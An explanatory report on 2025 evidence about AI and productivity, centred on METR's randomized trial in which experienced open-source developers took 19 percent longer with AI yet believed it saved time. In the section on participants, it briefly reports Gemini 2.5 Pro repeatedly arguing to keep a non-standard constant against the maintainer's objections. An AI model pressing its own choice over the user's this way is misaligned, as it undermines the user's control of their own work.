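# Real-World Productivity Evidence and AI Expectations in 2025

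## What was expected of AI in 2025 and how productivity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT introduced it to the general public in November 2022, and by 2025 many programmers and office workers used such tools every day. Researchers that year often found that the tools saved far less time or money than people had expected. In the best-known case, a randomized trial by the research organization METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had sped them up. A report that carried the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 95 percent of organizations had no return on generative AI.

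These findings came out in a year when the heads of leading AI companies were predicting machines as capable as people, or more capable, within a few years. Commentators soon cited the findings as evidence against those predictions. Whether that is fair depends on what the executives had claimed and on how many steps lie between a capable machine and a measurable productivity gain at work.

### The claims of early 2025

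In *Reflections*, a post on his blog from the first week of January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) wrote that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat (2025). Altman gave no date for AGI, but he made a more modest prediction that in 2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI already had AGI, he told excited fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

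Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave more specific dates. In an Anthropic statement after an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He thought this could be "the largest change to the global labor market in human history".

The most detailed forecast was AI 2027, published in April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to build better ones. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do the job of the best human programmer on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By August it has a system that does the same for all the mental work of AI research,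 and by December one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI 2027 predicted that the effect of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI (the single most likely year), not a firm date, and that their medians (the years by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario was "just one of many possible futures", though the one that seemed most likely to the group.

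AI 2027 describes what forecasters call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution. The word processor made typists faster but left most of the economy as it was, whereas steam power moved people off farms and into factory towns. OpenAI defines AGI by what a machine can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so a person can consistently expect AGI soon and transformative AI much later.

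Of these statements, only Altman's remark about company output could be tested directly in 2025 workplaces, and he had hedged it with "may". Amodei and Kokotajlo's group wrote mostly about systems that did not yet exist. But Kokotajlo's group also described mid-2025, when they expected agents to be impressive in theory "but in practice unreliable" and coding agents to sometimes save hours or even days. Reports of bungled office tasks fit this forecast fairly well, but reports of programmers losing time with AI fit it less well, because the scenario's acceleration starts with coding.

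### From a test score to national output

People who expect AI to reshape the economy soon usually start from a model's high score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. They expect workers who use the model to finish tasks sooner, those workers' firms to produce more, and national output to rise once enough firms do so. Each of these effects can fail to occur even if the previous step happens.

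Kokotajlo's group relied heavily on one benchmark result, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. METR found that the horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months for six years. Kokotajlo's group noted that it had doubled every four months since 2024. If the trend kept speeding up, they wrote, AI systems by March 2027 could succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

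It is unclear how far such a score carries over to a working day. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the host recalls spending 15 minutes on a mathematics problem meant for talented high-school students and getting nowhere. An OpenAI model that anyone can download, and that was not among the best of its time, solved it at once. The host's point was that society cares instead about what these systems do to the rest of human life.

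*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the paper on METR's trial, explains why benchmark results tend not to carry over to real work. Benchmark tasks are typically self-contained, need little background knowledge, and are graded by a computer, while real work often has none of these properties. Some experiments with people have the same limitation. In one that the paper cites, programmers with AI were 56 percent faster, but they were writing a very basic web server that had to pass a few automatic checks, and the models had probably seen a good deal of similar code in training. METR later ran an AI agent on a small set of the real tasks from its own trial. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.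 A benchmark with automatic grading would have counted such code as a success, even though someone would still have to finish the work.

The second link of the chain is about task-level productivity, the output per unit of input for a single piece of work. An accountant who needs 40 minutes for a tax return that used to take 50 has raised it. METR's trial measured it as a change in completion time:

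change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A minus sign means that AI saved time. The change for the accountant is −20 percent. A change in time is easy to confuse with a change in speed, but 20 percent less time means 1.25 times the speed, and 18 percent less time means about 1.22 times the speed.

Firm-level productivity is the same ratio for a whole company, such as the number of tax returns the accountant's office files per paid hour. It may not rise when the accountant works faster, because clients may send their papers late or the partner who signs every return may have no time for more. The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. For example, if coding takes 30 of every 100 hours a company needs to release a new version of its program, and AI doubles the speed of coding, the total falls to 85 hours and the company works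 1.18 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the total would still be 70 hours, and the company would work only 1.43 times as fast. In general, when the steps follow one another and AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

Even AI 2027, one of the boldest forecasts of 2025, expected overall progress to speed up much less than coding. In its scenario, the company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The company's progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because it still has to decide which experiments are worth running and find the computing power for them.

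A firm can also appear to produce more when it does not. Becker and colleagues note that AI can lead programmers to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one task into several smaller ones. A manager who counts lines of code or finished tasks would then see an increase.

The last step is aggregate productivity, the output per unit of input for a whole economy, usually measured as the value a country produces per hour worked. The effect at this level depends mostly on how much of the economy is affected. If firms that make up a tenth of the economy get 10 percent more from the same inputs, national output rises by about 1 percent. Some apparent gains may also cancel out, as when the accountant's office wins clients from a competitor. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, also takes time, and how long it takes has little to do with how good the technology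 is.

People try to estimate AI's diffusion from the adoption rate, the share of firms or workers who say they use AI, but that rate depends on what they are asked. Of the 16 programmers in METR's trial, 93 percent had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them went on to work with. Either figure could be reported as an adoption rate, but neither measures whether the programmers got more done.

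### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers the whole chain. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so on average the groups differ only in whether they get it. But a trial covers only the people and tasks that enter it, and these may differ from the ones that stay out. This bias is called a selection effect, and METR (2026) encountered it when it tried to repeat its experiment.

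Telemetry is activity data that software tools record automatically. For example, METR cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. Such data can cover millions of users, but they measure activity, and more activity may not mean more useful work.

Some researchers interview managers at companies and review individual AI projects, many of them pilots (limited trials before a decision on full use). This can show why a project failed, but the findings depend on a small, often hand-picked set of cases and on the researcher's own idea of success. Surveys put fixed questions to far more people, but they record what people believe, and people can be badly wrong about how much time a tool has saved them.

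Administrative records, such as payrolls, tax filings and the national accounts, are the most complete source. But they arrive late, and analysts struggle to separate the effect of AI on them from the effects of interest rates or a trade dispute.

### Why METR timed programmers

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It is a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center. EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* reproduces an early description in which the organization says it assesses whether the most advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic risks to society". Its founder, Beth Barnes, formerly worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It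 therefore had no product to defend when it published a result that embarrassed the makers of coding tools. It was also unlikely to attract people who think little of AI's prospects.

In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison called the trial a slightly different direction for METR. The trial connects to METR's usual work through AI research automation, the use of AI to develop better AI. Much of that development is programming. If AI tools make the programmers at an AI company much faster, better models may arrive sooner, and those models could speed up the next round of work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains that in some economic models of this loop, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. A handful of companies could go through the loop while national productivity figures stayed flat, and METR wanted to know early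 if that happened.

How likely this is remains a matter of judgment. For that pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records of predicting world events, among other things, whether AI would progress at three times its recent pace for some two-year period before 2029. The specialists' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the specialists' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. The two groups stayed far apart on what would follow. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year, the specialists' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters'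 was below 0.5 percent. Results from eighteen people are suggestive at best, but they point to AI doing long stretches of real research as evidence that would bring the superforecasters close to the specialists on the likelihood of acceleration.

In its 2025 progress report, METR calls tracking this acceleration a top priority and describes the programmer trial's method as promising for early warning. METR was already measuring the time horizon, which was rising steeply. A trial could show whether that rise made a difference to skilled people in their ordinary work.

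METR's trial was still only indirect evidence. The programmers in it maintained large open-source projects, while an AI laboratory may use better tools on newer and messier code. Programming speed is also only one part of research speed. Kokotajlo's group distinguished the two with a "progress multiplier", which compares how much progress a company makes in a week with and without AI, including the time spent waiting for experiments to run. In their story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, a year before the superhuman coder arrives. METR's trial could not measure this multiplier, but it could test an assumption behind it, that AI was already saving good programmers time.

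## How the METR trial was run and what it found

METR ran its trial from February to June 2025. It needed programmers who knew their projects thoroughly and would do part of their work without AI. Becker and colleagues looked for them through their own contacts, in Reddit forums on Python and machine learning, and among recent contributors to popular GitHub projects. Fifty-one programmers filled in a first survey, and about 20 of them had enough of a record on their project and enough time to take part. The results cover 16 of them. Most of the others left for reasons unrelated to the study, such as a pause in their project's development, and METR excluded one for widespread cheating.

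The 16 developers had typically worked as software engineers for more than a decade. On average, they had spent five years on the project they worked on in the trial and contributed 1,500 sets of changes to it. The projects were open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and averaged 1.1 million lines. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

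METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, because a bonus might have led them to split up their tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave them little reason to hurry, but that was equally true with and without AI.

### From task list to finished code

Each programmer first listed real work that the project needed, mostly bug fixes and new features. METR asked for at least ten tasks per person, with bigger jobs split into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take with AI.

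METR only then ran a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. Of the 246 tasks that the programmers completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 banned it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. When it was banned, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete that suggests whole lines of code, but they could still use search engines.

METR gave a subscription to Cursor Pro, the paid version of Cursor, to the 13 programmers who didn't already have one. All 16 had a 30-minute introductory call with basic training in Cursor. A programmer can type a request into Cursor in plain English, and a language model searches the project's files, proposes changes and can run tests. The model was usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both counted as state of the art in February and March, when the programmers did most of the work.

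The programmers did the tasks in whatever order they liked and usually recorded their screens. When the code was ready, they submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor normally reviews, and then made the corrections the reviewer asked for. They reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review, excluding time spent waiting for the reviewer. Tasks took two hours on average.

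One task was to fix a function in the JavaScript library stdlib that splits text into sentences. In "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function treated each exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The programmer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to the no-AI condition, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no further work after the review.

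Each of the 246 tasks was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can say how long any one of them would have taken the other way. But random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a large enough difference in their average times suggests that AI caused it.

### Why the tasks came before the coin flip

Several earlier field experiments counted code changes or lines of code, which AI can inflate. METR counted a fix as one task in its trial, whether the programmer wrote 20 lines or 200.

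The order also kept programmers in METR's trial from choosing which tasks to do with AI, because they committed to a list before learning where they could use it. If they had known in advance that AI would be available on Monday but not on Tuesday, they might have saved the repetitive tasks for Monday and the puzzles for Tuesday, and the difference in time between the two days would have come partly from the tasks. They also made their forecasts before the coin flip, so it couldn't influence the forecasts, and METR could use them as a measure of how hard each task was.

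In a simpler design, the researcher gives everyone the same task. This also keeps the task fixed, but the task is not one the programmer would have done anyway. In METR's trial, programmers chose their own tasks before randomization, which METR regards as a novel feature.

The design works only if programmers finish the tasks they listed, but three left seven no-AI tasks undone and four left six AI-allowed tasks undone. If the missing no-AI tasks were unusually hard, leaving them out would make work without AI look faster than it was, and work with AI look too slow by comparison. Among programmers who left none of these 13 tasks unfinished, AI-allowed tasks took 21 percent longer, close to the main result. Among those who finished all their no-AI tasks, whether or not they finished their AI-allowed ones, the figure was 42 percent. The difference shows how much an estimate can change when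 it is based on only some of the 16 programmers.

The programmers also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, most often because the task turned out to be too hard. They told METR that the ban on AI did not influence these decisions.

### From minutes to a percentage

The tasks ranged from a few minutes to several hours of work, so a handful of long ones could distort a simple comparison of averages. Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

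log *T* = α + β · *AI* + δ · log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the programmer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. *AI* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The equation uses logarithms to measure proportional changes, so a rise from 30 to 60 minutes counts as much as a rise from two hours to four.

- α sets the general level of the times.
- β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and no-AI tasks with the same forecast. It is the number that the trial was designed to find.
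- δ describes how strongly the actual time rises with the forecast. It takes out the part of the variation that comes from some tasks being bigger than others, which makes the estimate of β more precise.
- ε is everything else, such as a bug that turned out to have a second bug behind it.

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. To get the change in completion time, one therefore raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power β and subtracts 1:

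change in completion time = *e*^β − 1

In the published result, tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. This corresponds to a β of about 0.172, since *e*^0.172 is about 1.19.

The confidence interval comes from the same formula. The standard error of β, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if METR repeated the trial, is about 0.080. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.015 to 0.33. Converted into percentages, this is the interval METR reports, +2 to +39 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. The trial's data therefore fit a barely noticeable slowdown about as well as a severe one.

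Whether the interval includes zero depends on how it is calculated. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19 percent exactly. He then calculated the interval with a method suited to small groups, which leaves out one programmer at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. This interval runs from −0.2 to +41.6 percent, so it just includes zero. Becker and colleagues had also tried several methods, one of which gave a somewhat wider interval than their main one. By Lijo's calculation, a trial this small has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 25 percent or larger, and a reliable test for a 10 percent effect would need about 1,350 tasks.

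The results still contradict the belief that AI saved these programmers a fifth of their time, because a change of −20 percent lies far outside both intervals.

### Two reasons why 34 percent became 19

The average AI-allowed task took 34 percent longer than the average no-AI task. Becker and colleagues report this raw figure too, and explain that the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder. Before the coin flip, the programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the no-AI tasks. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in more than a quarter of such trials, so it is not evidence that the randomization was faulty. But the gap makes the raw figure overstate how much AI slowed the programmers, and the regression corrects for this by including the forecasts.

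This accounts for only part of the drop. Lijo kept the comparison of ordinary averages, corrected it for the forecasts, and got 24 percent. The remaining five points come from using logarithms. A regression on log time compares geometric means, which give very long tasks less weight than ordinary averages do. Suppose two tasks would each take 60 minutes without AI, but 30 and 120 minutes with it. The ordinary average rises 25 percent, from 60 to 75 minutes, while the geometric mean stays at 60, the square root of 30 × 120.

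Lijo's four estimates, all from the same 246 tasks, are as follows.

| Change in completion time | Corrected for forecasts | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric means (regression on log time) | +19% | +23% |
| Ordinary averages | +24% | +34% |

The two rows differ because the times of AI-allowed tasks were more spread out. Becker and colleagues treat *e*^β as a ratio of average times, which is correct only if the unexplained part of the times, ε, behaves the same way with and without AI. The greater spread suggests that it behaved slightly differently. The 24 percent figure is better for estimating how many extra hours the programmers spent, and the 19 percent figure is better for describing the typical task. METR's headline figure is the smallest of the four.

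The effect of AI may also have varied widely between programmers and tasks. Becker and colleagues estimate that three quarters of the programmers were slower with AI, so some of the others were probably faster. The data show little about individual tasks, because each task has only one measured time. Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. It could have saved a little time on most tasks and lost a lot on the rest.

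### What everyone had expected

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24 percent, from an average of roughly 112 minutes per task to 85. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

On a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, a programmer would have expected to need about 46 minutes with AI, needed 71, and afterward believed it had taken 48.

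The perception gap is 39 percentage points, the difference between the change people believed in (−20%) and the change METR measured (+19%). In the example, the gap is 23 minutes on an hour's work.

The programmers forecast AI's effect task by task, but their later estimate came from a single exit survey question about the whole trial. They answered with one number: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. Their exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after their last task. Given these differences, the small gap between the 24 percent forecast and the 20 percent estimate is weak evidence of whether they learned anything from the experience. Both figures were for a speedup, but AI had slowed them down.

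The programmers could judge reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time (1 would be a perfect correlation). They also had some idea of where AI would be useful. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the programmers had forecast a saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. But the programmers overestimated how much AI would help across the whole range of tasks.

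While the trial was still running, METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts who had no part in the work to guess the trial's result. It sent them a description of the trial, including details of the projects and of the programmers' experience with AI. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate guess, and about a third up to $100. The first version of the paper by Becker and colleagues contains the full results.

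| Predicted change in completion time | Economists | Machine-learning experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −39% | −38% |
| Median | −38% | −33% |
| Biggest predicted saving | −80% | −89% |
| Least favourable to AI | +82% | 0% |

On average, the economists and machine-learning experts expected the 60-minute task to take about 37 minutes, so both groups were further off than the programmers themselves. None of the 54 machine-learning experts predicted that AI would slow the programmers down. At least one economist did, but greatly overestimated the slowdown. Three quarters of the economists expected AI to save at least 26 percent of the time, and three quarters of the machine-learning experts expected it to save at least 20 percent.

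METR (2025) thought the developers' misjudgment was a more robust finding than the slowdown, and considered building its main chart around it with a phrase like "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The most favorable end of the trial's interval was close to no effect, but still far from what the programmers or experts had believed. METR also expected the misjudgment to carry over to other settings more readily than the 19 percent slowdown. It still put the slowdown in the title, because many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that they would mislead people if they played down an awkward result and were wrong about AI.

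That ranking seems right. A sceptic could dispute the 19 percent figure by choosing another estimator or another way to calculate the interval, but would have to find an error of nearly 40 points to eliminate the perception gap.

### Where the time went

METR used screen recordings to see how the programmers spent their time. Paid labellers watched 143 hours of video, 29 percent of the programmers' total time on their tasks, and recorded what was happening at a resolution of about ten seconds. After removing recordings with technical faults, cheating or a large mismatch with the reported time, Becker and colleagues had 74 tasks and 84 hours left to analyse.

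When programmers could use AI, they spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They instead wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the output. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9 percent of their time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took about 4 percent. They also spent a somewhat larger share of their time with nothing happening on the screen.

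AI took over some of the typing and searching, as the forecasters had presumably expected, but the programmers then spent the time on work that existed only because of the AI. These proportions alone can't show that the new work caused the slowdown. They also underweight long tasks, because the labellers began with the shorter recordings.

The recordings also show how well the programmers followed the rules. The labellers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, at least one apparently accidental. In about a sixth of the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, the programmer never prompted a model. The 19 percent is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, and the programmers could have avoided any slowdown by not using the tools.

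### Other ways of doing the sums

Much of the trial depends on times that the programmers reported themselves. Careless or biased reports of the time they spent with AI could have created a false slowdown. For tasks with recordings, Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis using the length of the video instead of the reported time. The slowdown was 25 percent by video and 24 percent by self-report on the same tasks. The programmers had apparently recorded their time accurately, even though they misjudged AI's overall effect by 39 points.

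Missing data was another weak point. When the trial ended, reviewers had not yet looked at the code for 27 tasks, about one in nine, so the time needed to correct it was unknown. Becker and colleagues filled each gap with the average for tasks of the same kind, which was 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 for no-AI tasks. They also tried two extreme assumptions. If every unreviewed AI-allowed task needed another hour of work and every unreviewed no-AI task needed no more work, the estimated slowdown was 23 percent. Under the reverse assumption, which heavily favoured AI, it was still 14 percent.

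METR also varied the regression. One version left out the forecasts, one used the forecasts of time with AI, and one allowed for some programmers being generally faster than others. All gave broadly similar slowdowns. METR had assigned 25 early tasks by a more complicated procedure than a coin flip, and without those tasks the estimated slowdown is 20 percent.

When Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks in each group from shortest to longest, the AI-allowed tasks took longer at nearly every point in the order. This suggests that the average slowdown didn't come from just a few extremely long tasks, as could happen if AI led someone astray for two days.

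These checks make it unlikely that the slowdown is an artifact of the calculations. But they all use data from the same 16 developers, so they can't show what would have happened with others.

### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues expected people to read too much into the result, and their paper has a table of claims for which they provide no evidence:

- **AI fails to speed up most software developers.** The 16 programmers and their projects do not represent the majority of software work.
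- **AI fails to speed up people in other fields.** The trial covered only software.
- **AI will fail to speed up these same programmers in the near future.** Progress is hard to predict, and it had been substantial over the previous five years.
- **Nobody could use the existing models to save time in this setting.** Cursor has a model produce relatively little text for each request, and better prompts or training on the particular project might have helped.
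- **Programmers with much more AI practice would lose time too.** The participants seemed competent with the tools, but far more experience could still make a difference.
- **AI helped none of these programmers.** Some of them probably worked faster with it.

METR says its results are compatible with large time savings on small, new projects, or for programmers working on unfamiliar code.

METR had learned to expect such misreadings from its work on the time horizon. That result applied to software tasks that a computer can grade, but many readers thought it covered all kinds of tasks, and METR later wished it had stated the limits more clearly in its blog post. For the programmer trial, METR assumed that most people would see only the main chart, so it used the chart's title and subtitle to say how experienced the programmers were, how large their projects were, and how few people and tasks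 the trial had included.

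## Why the developers were slower, and how far the result can be trusted

Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and checked each against the surveys, interviews, recordings and subsets of the tasks. Some concern the programmers and their projects, some concern the AI tools, and some concern the experiment itself, which might have caused a slowdown that would not occur in ordinary work.

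| Verdict | Possible reasons for the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Too much faith in AI; familiarity with the code; large, complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the model lacks |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; bigger versions of the same task with AI; the order of the tasks; bias in who took part; a preference for easy work over fast work; poorer first drafts; weak skills with AI tools; waiting for output; failure to get the most out of the models |
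| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; a poor measure of time; a poor statistical method; outdated models |

These conclusions are tentative. The trial was only just large enough to measure one average effect, so a difference between two subgroups could easily be due to chance. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

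### The five likely reasons

Of the possible explanations for the slowdown, the developers' familiarity with the code has the best support from the trial itself. For tasks in the second half, developers rated in advance how well they knew that type of work, from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they rated 4 or 5, and on tasks they could do from memory. Experts have little to look up, so AI can save them less time. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a new version of the code, estimated that AI saved three hours. Another said that an AI agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

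The AI's output was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes that Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up. One programmer lost at least an hour this way before writing the code by hand. They also spent time on the code they accepted. Three quarters of the programmers said they read every line, 56 percent said they often had to make major changes, and all of them had to change something.

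If checking one AI answer takes five minutes, a programmer who accepts 44 percent of answers checks about 2.3 for each one accepted, which takes more than 11 minutes. Each accepted answer has to save that much time for the programmer to break even. The acceptance rate alone can't show that checking took this long, because a programmer might reject a bad answer at a glance.

The projects were about ten years old on average, and programmers reported that the AI did worse in large and complicated code. One tried it on a big reorganization and felt that it "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another watched it edit unrelated parts of a long file. Maintainers also know a lot about such projects that isn't written down. One participant described a line that looks unnecessary but has to stay because older data depend on it. The model was never given the data, and it is hard to explain every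 such case in a prompt.

AI agents working alone on these projects had similar trouble. They often wrote the core of a solution but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

The evidence that project size and unwritten knowledge slowed the developers comes mostly from their own remarks and from a contrast with earlier trials, in which people wrote small new programs. The trial can't separate the effects of these two factors from the effect of familiarity, because nearly everyone in it was an expert on a big, established project.

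Unlike the other four factors, too much faith in AI can explain why the slowdown continued but not what caused it. When AI was allowed, the developers were free not to use it, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

### What METR could and could not rule out

The programmers mostly used the best models of the time, so outdated models were not the problem. The software engineer Sean Goedecke praised the trial for this in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* and complained that many studies of AI rely on GPT-4o or even older models. An unfamiliar code editor is also an unlikely cause. Some programmers used Cursor for AI-allowed tasks and a quite different editor for the rest, but the slowdown was still 24 percent among those who used similar editors for both. METR judged the other four reasons unlikely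 based on the recordings and alternative calculations described above.

Programmers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. They wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast work on AI-allowed tasks. If the extra lines were useful, the 19 percent figure overstates the loss. But a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in six such trials, and extra lines need not be useful. The programmers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if expansion had caused the slowdown. METR left the question open, which seems right because the evidence on expanded tasks depends on self-reports from people who had misjudged AI's effect on their time.

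METR's two-hour target also made the tasks smaller than usual. Small, clearly defined tasks should suit an AI model, but they also suit an expert, so it is unclear whether this made the measured slowdown larger or smaller.

The programmers may also have got less out of the models than they could have. A normal request in Cursor uses no more than a few thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With more tokens, a programmer could have a model attempt the same task many times and a second model pick the best attempt. Nobody in the trial worked like this, and AI might have saved time if they had. But the earlier experiments that found large savings also used few tokens, so this can't explain why METR's result was so different.

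### Two participants

Domenic Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. He did his tasks on weekends in March and April 2025. He had little experience with coding agents, partly because his employer, Google, doesn't let its staff use most outside AI tools at work.

One of Denicola's AI-allowed tasks was to write many tests for known bugs. The agent ignored simple conventions, such as linking each test to the bug it covered, even though the neighboring folders were full of examples. Denicola kept refining his instructions until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row. Then it would go wrong, often bizarrely, and he would restart it with the same instructions. He had expected the task to take an hour, but it took four hours and 20 minutes. On another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding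 a constant that isn't in the web standard, and responded to his objections with polite arguments for keeping it.

He sometimes enjoyed this more than writing the code himself. Getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, though he doubted it was faster. On tasks without AI, he started the screen recording and wrote code without distractions, knowing someone might watch.

Quentin Anthony, who trains AI models and worked on the GPT-NeoX project, was one of four participants who were faster with AI, needing 38 percent less time, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He told the newsletter Engineering Enablement that he had assumed everyone else was gaining too, and was shocked when METR sent him a draft of the paper.

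Anthony thinks the result depends on whether the task suits the model. He recommends AI for documentation, tests and tidying up existing code, and is more careful about using it for new functions. If the model has not produced a working function after ten minutes, he writes it himself. He also starts a new chat when a model begins to repeat itself, because irrelevant text earlier in the conversation can make its answers worse.

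Anthony's list of suitable tasks includes writing tests, which caused one of Denicola's worst overruns. The project may explain the difference, because a test for jsdom has to follow the conventions of a very large codebase. Anthony's 38 percent speedup is also uncertain, because METR's data contain only ten tasks from GPT-NeoX, five with AI and five without.

### Why the slowdown went unnoticed

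Anthony was right that AI made him faster, but most of the other developers believed the same and were wrong, so feeling faster was a poor guide to whether AI had sped up their work.

One explanation is that AI made the work easier and the developers mistook that for speed. Some said that AI-assisted work took less effort, and one said he "didn't really think about some of the problems". Another noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69 percent kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think this means the developers got something valuable from it, and doubt that misjudged speed was the only reason. Easier work can be worthwhile even if each task takes longer, for instance if it leaves someone with the energy to work another hour in the evening. But people who wrongly think a tool saves them time would also keep using it, so the 69 percent figure isn't enough to tell the two motives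 apart.

People may also not count the time they spend waiting for the AI. One programmer spent the wait on Twitter, while another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. But an hour's work took 71 minutes with AI, and waiting was only 4 percent of that, or about three minutes, while the perception gap was 23 minutes. Even if the programmers had also forgotten all the time they spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output, another six minutes or so, most of the gap would remain. Some of the extra idle time in the recordings may also have come from programmers still waiting after the AI had finished.

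Anthony's own explanation is that when AI finally solves a long-standing bug, people remember how pleasant it was compared with struggling alone and forget how long it took. An early success with a dull chore also tempts them to try AI on less suitable tasks. After half an hour without a result, they can start again by hand or give the model another half hour, and the time already spent makes it harder to stop.

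This fits the data fairly well. Programmers had real successes to remember, such as the three hours saved on Git hooks, and they weren't slowed down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. They also estimated the effect over the whole trial in a single exit question, so memorable cases could have dominated their answers. But METR didn't ask for an estimate after each task, so nobody can check whether programmers misjudged the effect while they worked or when they looked back.

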